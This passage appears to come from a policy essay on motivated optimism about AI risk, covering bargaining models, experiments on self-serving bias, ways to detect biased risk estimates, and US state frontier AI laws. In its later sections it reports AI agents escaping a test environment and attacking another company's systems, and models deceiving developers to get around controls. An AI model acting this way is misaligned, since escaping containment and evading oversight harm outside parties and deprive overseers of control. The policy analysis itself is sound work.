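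The countries are also not independent cases. France, Germany and Italy wrote one paper together. The G7's 2025 statement on AI, which does not contain the word "safety", is a single text from seven governments, some of which may have been trying to avoid a quarrel with the United States. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power, and at present one mostly plays down the danger while the other plays it up. Any measured link between stakes and views would therefore depend almost entirely on how researchers scored those two.

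Governments' views could also affect their industries' stakes, since a government that already thinks AI is safe will probably attract more AI companies. President Macron had supported technology start-ups since 2017, six years before Mistral was founded.

Researchers could find more cases inside a single country. The US Congress has 535 members, and companies choosing a site for a data centre often reject several districts that came close. Researchers could compare members whose districts narrowly won a data centre with members whose districts narrowly lost one, using what each had said about AI before the decision as a baseline. This would still measure statements rather than beliefs, unless the members also agreed to give their estimates of the risk in confidence.

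## Does sincere optimism win a better deal in negotiations?

A low estimate of the danger from AI can comfort people or free them to do something profitable. It could also help them in negotiations over who pays for safety. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that someone who believes a false claim doesn't show the signs that give a liar away and is spared the mental effort of lying.

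A sincere belief can also work as a commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that negotiators can gain by making themselves unable to give way, because the other side must then give way or lose the deal. A state that sincerely thinks a safety agreement is worth little will refuse to concede much for it. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalized the point in 2007, showing that in almost every kind of strategic interaction, a player can benefit from some distortion of its own preferences because of how its opponents respond.

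### Two states and one bill

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost each of two states 160, the risk is 10%, and an agreement would halve it. The agreement is then worth 8 to each state and costs 10 in total. The states split the cost so that they gain equally. If both have accurate beliefs, they see a total gain of 6, so each pays 5 and gains 3.

Now suppose one state sincerely puts the risk at 5%. It values the agreement at only 4, so the total gain appears to be 2. If they split that gain equally, the optimist pays 3 and the realist pays 7. But the agreement is actually worth 8 to each, so the optimist gains 5 and the realist gains 1. If both states put the risk at 5%, they think the agreement is worth 8 in total, less than it costs, so they don't sign it and neither gains anything.

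| True gains (first state, second state) | Second state is a realist | Second state is an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| First state is a realist | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| First state is an optimist | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state does best as an optimist if the other is a realist, and as a realist if the other is an optimist. A state that does not know which type it will face gains more from optimism as long as the chance of meeting another optimist is below two-thirds. If states kept turning optimistic until there was no more advantage in it, two-thirds of them would be optimists. Talks between randomly matched states would then fail 44% of the time, and the average state would gain about 1.7 instead of 3.

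The most profitable belief is very close to a disastrous one. An optimist bargaining with a realist gains an extra half unit for every unit it lowers its valuation of the agreement, until it values the agreement at 2 and gains 6. If it values the agreement any lower, there is no deal.

All this assumes that each side knows what the other believes before making an offer. A realist that doesn't know the optimist's low valuation may propose that each state pay 5. The optimist will refuse, and both will miss out on a deal that would have benefited them.

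The optimist also needs the realist to know its beliefs without adopting them. If the realist is half persuaded and now values the agreement at 6, the optimist has to contribute 4 instead of 3. If the realist is fully persuaded, there is no agreement. The theory of self-deception is mainly about persuading others that a claim is true, which could ruin this deal. The theory fits better when an optimist wants no agreement, as when an AI developer tries to convince a regulator that a test is unnecessary.

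### Why not just bluff?

A strategic optimist could value the agreement at 8 but claim to value it at 4. If the other side believes the claim, the strategic optimist pays 3 and gains 5, as a sincere optimist would. If the other side insists on equal payments, the strategic optimist can back down, pay 5 and still gain 3, while the sincere optimist refuses and gains nothing.

Sincere optimism therefore does better than bluffing only if it is much more convincing. A bluffer who succeeds a quarter of the time gains 3.5 on average. A sincere optimist would have to convince the other side more than 70% of the time to beat that. Such a gap is more plausible for a state than for a single negotiator, because hundreds of officials may know what a government really thinks, and any of them could expose a bluff.

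### Does believing a claim make it more convincing?

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both halves of Trivers's idea. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and placed them in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had come in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everybody privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a reward for accuracy.

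People who expected to persuade someone put their chance at 62% on average, compared with 58% for the others. The correct average is 50%. The difference between the two groups would not have been statistically significant without one participant's answer, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 61% compared with 54%.

The interviewees then received a hint about their results that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some gained or lost confidence by luck. Ten extra percentage points of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about three points. Interviewees could say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. Confidence still helped after the researchers controlled for this stated chance, so manner probably mattered too. But the prospect of persuading someone had raised confidence by only four to six points, which would raise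 an interviewer's estimate by one or two points.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) similarly found that people who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance, looked for information in ways that brought them flattering feedback, and became more persuasive as their confidence rose.

These participants were making claims about themselves, whereas negotiators also argue about the outside world. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied such arguments at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign debaters to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued about topics such as breaking up technology companies. Once they had prepared, the two sides differed by 7 percentage points in how likely they thought relevant factual statements were to be true,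 and by 6 points in how likely they thought one side was to win the same debate in other rooms.

Hearing the opposing case for an hour did not reliably narrow these gaps, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters were roughly half as biased about the facts but just as biased about which side would win. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side received slightly higher scores, though the difference fell short of statistical significance.

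Law students show a larger effect. In Spamann (2024), students were randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court case. More than half of those arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those arguing for the respondent. Asking the students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

Diplomats who have to argue that AI safety measures are excessive may come to believe it, even if they have no personal stake in AI. Similarly, those who have to argue that the danger is grave may become more alarmed.

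### When both sides believe their own case

If sincere optimism works like a game of chicken, talks should fail when both sides have it. The best-known test is a 1995 experiment in which pairs of people negotiated over a road accident. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and their legal fees rose every five minutes. If they didn't agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

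Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes an experiment in which some pairs of negotiators learned their roles before reading the evidence and others only afterwards. 28% of the pairs who knew their roles while reading failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review this and related experiments and conclude that evaluating information selectively produces self-serving bias, which causes deadlock.

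*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) later used the same case with 49 pairs of business students. In pairs that settled, the motorcyclist's prediction of the award exceeded the driver's by an average of $6,562. In the ten pairs that did not settle, the average gap was $41,800. When participants first listed the weaknesses of their own case, only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

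The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their roles from the start. But the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect.

Evidence from real disputes is consistent with the original experiments. Babcock and Loewenstein report that teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania had self-serving ideas of fairness, and that this bias contributed to strikes. As Autor notes, the study was not an experiment, and the two sides may have answered the researchers strategically.

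These studies are good evidence that mutual optimism can prevent a deal, but much weaker evidence on whether an optimist gets better terms from a realist. In the 1995 experiment, both members of a pair learned their roles at the same stage, so it roughly compared pairs of optimists with pairs of realists. The theory's main prediction is about mixed pairs. To test it, researchers could tell one member of each pair their role before they read the evidence and the other only afterwards, then see who gets the better settlement.

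### When there is enough to go round

Optimism does less harm when there is more to gain from a deal. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, gave 190 people in Lausanne either an easy or a hard quiz. An easy quiz tends to make people overconfident, because they don't realise that everyone else found it easy too. Pairs then had ten minutes to divide a sum of money that depended on their combined performance.

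Talks failed in 15% of pairs after the easy quiz and 4% after the hard one. Among pairs who took the easy quiz, talks failed in 28% of those with 20 Swiss francs to divide and in none of those with 39. The pairs with more money had also done better on the quiz, so the size of the sum may not fully explain the difference.

The two-state example gives a similar result. Suppose the agreement is worth 14 to each state instead of 8, and optimists again value it at half that. Two optimists now think it is worth 14 in total, which is still more than the cost of 10. They sign, pay 5 each and gain 9 each, so they do as well in the talks as two realists would. A lone optimist would gain 12.5 and leave the realist with 5.5. Each state therefore does best to be an optimist, whatever the other believes.

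Sincere optimism is most likely to prevent agreements that are only slightly better than no agreement. Two optimistic states might still agree to report AI accidents to each other, which takes little effort, but fail to agree on a delay in training new models that would require a large sacrifice.

### Fairness in climate talks

Climate negotiations are a closer precedent for AI than road accidents, since states have spent decades arguing over how to share the cost of a public good. For a 2011 paper, Peter Kriss and colleagues surveyed American and Chinese students about who should bear the economic burden of cutting emissions. Each group's idea of a fair division favoured its own country, and the disagreement shrank when the researchers hid which countries were involved. The students were probably sincere, since their answers would not affect any treaty.

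In a 2010 study, Andreas Lange and colleagues surveyed people involved in climate policy around the world. The cost of different fairness rules to each country or region could explain which rules respondents thought it supported. This is evidence about real negotiations, but it cannot show whether negotiators believed in the rules or merely found them useful.

Both studies concern fairness, not the size of the danger, but a biased view of fairness can have the same effect on the talks. If each state in the two-state example accepts that the agreement is worth 8 but sincerely thinks its fair share of the cost is 3, they will offer 6 between them and fall 4 short.

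An unequal history between bargaining partners can also trigger self-serving beliefs about what settlement is fair, as Dezső and Loewenstein (2019) found in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*. In talks on AI, a country with no frontier developers might sincerely believe that those who created the danger should pay to reduce it, while a country with several might be just as sincere in believing that it has already done its share through safety research that benefits everyone.

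Neither climate study measured whether a country with self-serving beliefs got better terms than it would have got with accurate ones.

### How the other side can respond

Experienced observers expect people to believe what suits them. Schwardmann and colleagues asked judges at the two online competitions to predict how much factual beliefs would differ between debaters on opposing sides. The judges predicted a gap of about 10 percentage points, and the actual gap was 8. Negotiators may be less alert to their own bias. Babcock and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who had been told about self-serving bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune.

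An optimist can keep a bargaining advantage even when a realist discounts the optimist's forecast. The realist can think the 5% estimate is wrong and still know that the optimist will refuse to pay more than 4. The realist must then choose between gaining 1 and gaining nothing.

The realist could also try to change the optimist's mind. It would gain 3 instead of 1 if the optimist's estimate returned to 10%, so it could justify spending up to 2 on evidence that would achieve this. The debating study suggests that exchanging arguments would not be enough, but a new test result might be.

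A state that expects many negotiations can also refuse to reward convenient beliefs. Suppose the two states will discuss ten similar agreements. If the realist accepted the optimist's terms every time, it would gain 10 in total and the optimist would gain 50. If the realist refused the first two and the optimist then became realistic, each state would gain 3 from each of the other eight, or 24 in total. Refusing works only if the optimist's belief responds to the losses it causes. An honest optimist would not give in, and both states would lose all ten agreements.

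### Optimism at home and at the table

A state that underrates the danger will also prepare badly for it. Suppose a separate precaution costs 3 and is worth 5 at the true risk. A state that believes the risk is half its true level values the precaution at only 2.5, so it declines and misses a net gain of 2, which cancels everything its optimism gained in the talks.

A state could try to avoid this loss by sending a sincere optimist to negotiate while realists make its other decisions. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can benefit from using an agent whose incentives differ from their own. The envoy would honestly refuse to pay more than 4, while the government, whose own optimism would be only strategic, would still buy the precaution at home.

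The tactic works only if the envoy has real authority to refuse, because otherwise the other side can wait for ministers to overrule the envoy. But ministers who give up the power to overrule may lose an agreement they know they need, especially if the other state has also sent an optimist. Ministers who rely on the envoy for information may also adopt the envoy's low estimate of the risk and start to neglect precautions at home.

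An envoy's optimism is weak evidence of a deliberate tactic, because leaders often appoint people who already agree with them, and envoys who argue a case for months may come to believe it.

Alarm brings no such advantage when states are dividing a bill. A state that put the risk at 15% would value the agreement at 12 and pay 7 of the 10, but really gain only 1. Alarm could, however, help a state that wants its rival to accept limits. A country that is behind in AI may benefit from persuading the leading country to slow down, and its warnings may be more convincing if its negotiators believe them.

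### Has this happened in AI negotiations?

None of the best-known AI negotiations up to late 2026 shows that a state won better terms by sincerely underrating the danger. To show this, we would need to know what its negotiators privately believed, whether they rated the danger lower because safety measures were burdensome, and whether the other side conceded more because of those beliefs. We cannot establish these things from governments' statements and the agreements they signed.

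France, Germany and Italy bargained hard over the EU's AI Act, but apparently did not change their view of the danger. The agreement between the United States and China in autumn 2026 did not divide a known burden, so we cannot tell whether one side took on less than its share.

A state may bargain hard for many reasons other than sincere optimism. In the two-state example, a state that knew the agreement was worth 8 might still contribute only 3 because it could wait longer, had something else the other side wanted, or bluffed successfully. The final terms alone would not distinguish it from a sincere optimist.

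Researchers could adapt the road accident experiment by asking officials to read the same report on the danger of AI and then negotiate a mock safety agreement. Some would learn before reading the report that their side would bear most of the cost, and others only afterwards. If those who knew from the start privately estimated a lower risk and paid less than the others, that would be the first good evidence that both parts of the theory apply to AI.

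## How can motivated optimism be detected and weakened?

Someone who says the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% may have weighed the evidence fairly (an honest optimist), be hiding a higher estimate (a strategic optimist) or have come to believe what suits them (a sincere free-rider). To tell which, outsiders have to look at how that person's beliefs form and change.

### Signs that separate the three

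| What to check | Honest optimist | Strategic optimist | Sincere free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public estimates | Agree | Private estimate is higher | Agree |
| Estimates after safety becomes cheaper, with no new evidence | Stay the same | Only the public one may rise | Both rise |
| Treatment of equally reliable tests | Same for good and bad news | Same in private | Harsher on bad news |
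| Errors over many forecasts | In both directions | Public forecasts too hopeful, private ones balanced | Both too hopeful |
| Offer of a cheap, confidential test | Usually accepts | Usually accepts | Often declines |

These are only tendencies, and each sign can have other causes.

A gap between a company's private and public statements is the best evidence of strategic optimism, and a court can order the company to hand over documents that would reveal such a gap. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies while assuring the public that it tested models under close supervision. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed"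 signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

A company that understood the signs and stayed quiet was a strategic optimist, whereas one that missed them may have been a sincere free-rider or merely careless. The state also says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If managers knew this when they gave their assurances, they were hiding what they believed, but if they counted the incidents only after the attack, they probably had not been looking. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

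The most direct sign of motivated belief is an estimate that changes with the stakes, as in the experiments on solution aversion. In real life, stakes and evidence tend to change together. For example, OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI new evidence of danger, which should change an honest optimist's mind. But it had also given the company a reputation to repair, and a stricter law would bind its rivals too. A cleaner test would ask a company's staff in confidence about the danger before and after a government offers to pay for safety tests, because the offer would make safety cheaper without providing new evidence of danger.

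Checking bad news more strictly than good news is easy to defend in any single case. Suppose a safety test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. A developer accepts every reassuring result but repeats every alarming one, and acts only if the second test agrees. It will miss 36% of dangerous models instead of 20%, but its false alarms will fall from 20% to 4%. This policy might be sensible if false alarms did serious harm and missed dangers did little. A campaigner who does the reverse, repeating only the reassuring tests, will call 36% of harmless models dangerous. Auditors could compare how often a company repeats its tests after good and bad results, but a difference might not show bias, because people can reasonably demand more proof of a result that surprises them.

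Forecasting errors that all fall on one side are stronger evidence of bias when the forecasts are independent. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, ten independent forecasts would all turn out too hopeful only about once in 1,000 attempts. But forecasts about AI are rarely independent, and one unexpected advance can make ten of them wrong in the same way. Comparing a company's forecasts with those of people who have no stake is therefore more informative, and Gao's claim about employees' forecasting errors lacked this comparison. Rare events are also poor tests of forecasts. If ten separate accidents each have a 15% chance of happening and an optimist puts each at 1%, there is still about a 20% chance that none will happen and the optimist will look right.

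Refusing easily obtained information is also suspicious, but an honest optimist may decline a test because they expect it to find nothing, and a company may fear that a bad result will be used against it in court. Offering the result in confidence, with no written record, would remove the legal worry but not the desire to avoid disturbing news.

Some people stay ignorant to have an excuse for acting selfishly, but even in experiments, researchers can detect this motive only by comparing groups. In a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, people who chose to learn the consequences of their actions were 7 percentage points more likely to act altruistically than people who were simply told, according to Linh Vu's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Researchers cannot tell from that gap which of the people who chose not to know wanted an excuse.

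Outsiders may not know whether a company has looked for risks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Withholding finished assessments would suggest strategic optimism, and never carrying them out, strategic ignorance, but the assessments may also have been late.

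### Why a bet catches a liar

Suppose somebody offers an optimist 3 now for a promise to pay 100 if a particular AI accident happens within a year. An honest optimist who puts the chance at 1% expects to gain 2 and should accept. A strategic optimist who says 1% but believes 6% expects to lose 3, so refusing the bet would reveal that they don't believe their stated estimate. A sincere free-rider also believes 1% and accepts, so the bet can't distinguish them from the honest optimist. If the evidence supports 15%, the sincere free-rider will lose 12 on average without expecting to.

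Payments for accuracy work in the same way. A common method deducts an amount proportional to (*r* − *x*)², where *r* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes *p* but reports *r* expects an extra deduction of

*B* × (*p* − *r*)²

where *B* sets the size of the stakes. If *B* is 10,000, the strategic optimist expects to lose 25 by saying 1% instead of 6%. The sincere free-rider expects to lose nothing, although on the evidence the false belief costs 196.

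Bets and accuracy payments show what people believe, but not why. In the road accident experiment by Babcock and colleagues, participants earned money or course credit for accurately guessing the judge's award. Among those who received no other help, opponents' guesses still differed by an average of $21,783. If participants had merely been exaggerating, the reward should have narrowed the gap.

A strategic optimist might accept a bet they expect to lose if the lie is worth more than the expected loss. If the lie is worth 50 and they expect to lose 3 for every 100 staked, only a stake above about 1,700 would deter them. Refusing a bet doesn't prove that someone is lying either, because some honest people don't gamble. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so bets would have to concern smaller events, such as whether a model will break out of a test environment this year.

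### When alarm is convenient

The same checks apply to people who say the danger is great, because alarm can serve their interests too. Safety organisations raise money from donors who fear a catastrophe. Campaigners gain status as the threat they warned about becomes more prominent, and companies that sell security or testing gain customers. A developer that calls its model dangerously powerful is also advertising the model. In a group that expects high estimates of the risk, someone who lowers theirs may lose friends.

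Some alarm may therefore be strategic. A person who says the chance of an accident is 30% should be willing to pay 10 now for a promise of 100 if it happens. Someone who says 30% but believes 5% would expect to lose 5 on the same deal. As with optimism, the bet would not expose a person who had sincerely come to believe 30% because it was convenient. We would have to see whether their estimate fell when their funding no longer depended on it, or whether they avoided studies that might reassure them.

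AI companies have far more money at stake than safety organisations, but that does not mean that optimism is the more biased side. The experiments do not show that bias grows steadily with the size of the stake, and nobody has measured how the effect of money compares with that of status or friendship. A researcher who gave up a higher salary to work on safety has shown that money is not their main motive, but loyalty to colleagues could still bias them. Someone who works on safety at a frontier developer may have motives for both optimism and pessimism.

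### What an accusation of bias proves

Anyone can accuse anyone else of motivated reasoning. A critic can say that developers play down the risk to protect their profits, and a developer can reply that critics exaggerate it to protect their grants. Similar accusations could be made about climate change or nuclear war. We learn very little from an explanation that fits every opinion this easily. It becomes useful only when it predicts something that could be false, such as that risk estimates will rise when safety gets cheaper.

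Proving that someone is biased does not settle who is right. Suppose you put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, then hear one person's verdict. A neutral analyst misjudges 10% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A company insider calls half of dangerous models safe but only 1% of safe models dangerous. A campaigner has the opposite bias. The table shows how likely you should think it is that the model is dangerous after each verdict.

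| Verdict | From the neutral analyst | From the insider | From the campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 1.2% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| "Dangerous" | 50% | 85% | 18% |

The insider's reassurance is weaker evidence than the analyst's, but it should still lower your estimate. If the insider called every model safe, you would learn nothing and stay at 10%. The insider's bias never turns a reassuring verdict into evidence of danger. Verdicts that go against a person's interests are the most informative, which is why a warning from the insider or a reassurance from the campaigner should change your estimate so much. However, we can misjudge people's interests, since an employee who resigns with a warning gives up a salary but may gain an audience.

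A known motive is therefore a good reason to get a second opinion, and a poor reason to ignore the argument.

### Asking people to argue against themselves

Telling people about self-serving bias does not seem to help. In earlier research by Babcock and colleagues, it affected neither the size of the bias nor how often people settled. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. It reduced the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676 and halved their legal fees, in addition to the large fall in failed negotiations.

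Other experiments they review had similar results. Asking people why they might be wrong reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias, and telling people to "consider the opposite" stopped them from interpreting new information to suit their existing views.

The road accident result is less secure than it looks, because only nine pairs failed to settle without the exercise and one with it. The instructions also told participants that people are often surprised by the judge's decision because they overlook their own weaknesses, so some may have become more moderate because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Participants also had all the evidence in front of them, whereas an AI developer can't list a danger it has never looked for. A developer that wants to look careful could also list only trivial weaknesses.

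The exercise takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway. A developer's safety case could include the strongest reasons to think the model is dangerous, and a rival or outside expert could judge whether the list is serious. A group campaigning for a pause could likewise publish the strongest reasons to think the danger is small.

### Deciding before anyone knows who will pay

People judge fairness differently once they know which side they are on. Babcock and colleagues describe a study by Messick and Sentis in which one person worked 7 hours and received $25, while another worked 10 hours. People who imagined working the 10 hours thought they deserved about $35 on average, but those who imagined the other person working the 10 hours thought $30 was fair.

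In the original road accident experiment, people who read the evidence before learning their roles settled more often, although a later replication found a smaller effect. AI developers could similarly agree on how to respond to test results before seeing them. Suppose ten developers know that a test will show one of their models to be dangerous, but not whose. Delaying that model would cost its developer 50 and reduce every developer's expected losses by 10. Before the test, each developer has a one-in-ten chance of losing 50, which is an expected loss of 5, and expects to gain 10, so all ten should accept a rule that requires the delay. After the test, the developer of the dangerous model is 40 worse off under the rule and has a reason to find fault with the test.

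An early agreement helps only if the unlucky developer cannot easily rewrite it. It would also help less in talks between states about sharing costs, because everyone already knows which states lead in AI.

### Making the truth hard to avoid

Giving people information by default is one of the best-supported remedies. Vu reports that 55% of people chose altruistically when researchers told them the consequences, compared with 39% when they had to ask. A company could automatically send every safety result to its directors and safety staff. But 45% of participants chose selfishly even when they knew the consequences, and an automatic system can only send results from tests that somebody has run.

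Vu also suggests making the ethical option the default and avoiding a strongly moral tone, because people may choose ignorance when they feel their self-image is threatened. That advice still needs testing. If it is right, accusing developers of self-deception could make them less willing to examine the risks.

Two other remedies rest mainly on theory. Bénabou's model implies that groups should protect dissenters before bad news makes everyone want to silence them. Companies could also bar the people who judge a model's safety from owning company shares. Nobody has tested whether this would make their judgments about AI more accurate.

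### Making safety cheaper

These remedies leave the motive in place. Making safety cheaper weakens the motive, because people then gain less from a convenient belief. The solution aversion experiments support this approach, as does the finding that people avoid information less when acting fairly costs them less.

In the five-actor example, lowering the price of a contribution from 10 to 2 means that an actor will contribute if it believes the risk is at least 2%, rather than 10%. An actor that has persuaded itself the risk is only 5% will then contribute without changing its belief, but one that has reached 1% still won't, because it thinks the contribution is worth only 1. Governments therefore have a reason to subsidise safety before convenient beliefs become extreme. Shared tests and rules that bind rivals equally would also reduce what an actor gives up by holding back, since much of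 that is ground lost to competitors. Neither subsidies nor shared rules would remove the motive for optimism that comes from dread.

### What three American state laws can do

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws' main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

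| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special protection for AI whistleblowers | Some safety staff | None | Some safety staff |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
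| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't protect a strategic optimist, who isn't speaking in good faith. It also doesn't, in principle, protect a sincere free-rider whose statements are unreasonable. In practice, experts disagree so much that a company could probably defend a very low risk estimate as reasonable.

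**Whistleblower protection** mainly addresses strategic optimism and the silencing of dissent. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors at least quarterly, which makes bad news harder for leaders to avoid.

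California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the coverage. An engineer who happens to discover a danger while training a model may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The special protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Illinois uses the same narrow definition of who qualifies.

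Whistleblower laws also depend on somebody inside the company seeing the danger. If worried employees have left, or the whole staff shares a convenient belief, nobody will have anything to report.

**Incident reports** make it harder to explain bad news away. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so one that is slow to accept what has happened gets more time. New York's 72-hour deadline can start earlier. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses the second starting point. Developers in New York and Illinois therefore can't delay the deadline by refusing to accept that an incident has occurred when the facts make it obvious.

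A developer can still avoid learning the facts. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, days later. A developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report than a careful one, and may look safer as a result.

The definition of an incident is also narrow, covering only death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Constantin says the July breakouts did not trigger California's reporting rule, and the other two states use almost the same definition. OpenAI has asked California to cover models that are still in training or testing and could break into other organisations' systems.

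Even accurate incident reports may do little to expose a gap between what a company knows and what it tells the public, because California, New York and Illinois keep individual reports confidential. The states publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

New York's RAISE Act gives more power to officials who have no shares in the companies. A new office will receive the incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The office can also write further reporting rules, according to the Assembly's version of the final amendments (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). That could help if developers start to overlook dangers that the law does not mention. But the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight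 office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). If these teams remain small, they may have to rely on the companies to explain the reports, and could pick up the companies' optimism.

The fines are also small. For a company large enough for the main duties to apply, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. As with the penalty for not testing, a fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule, and delaying a major model could easily cost more than $1 million.

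**Annual audits** in Illinois address selective scrutiny and the financial interests of the people who judge safety. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and must assess whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. Latham & Watkins note in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that neither California nor New York requires anything comparable.

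The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the work again next year. The act also does not stop the developer's own evaluators from owning shares. More importantly, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the act's transparency rules and its own safety framework, not whether the model is safe. The auditor could therefore fail a strategic optimist that promises a test and secretly skips it, but pass a sincere free-rider that never promised the test because it saw no need for it.

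Illinois could reduce this problem by requiring each developer, before an audit begins, to give its auditor a list of the strongest reasons to think its models are dangerous and a list of the dangers it chose not to test for. The auditor could then compare the untested dangers with the delays that bad test results would have caused.
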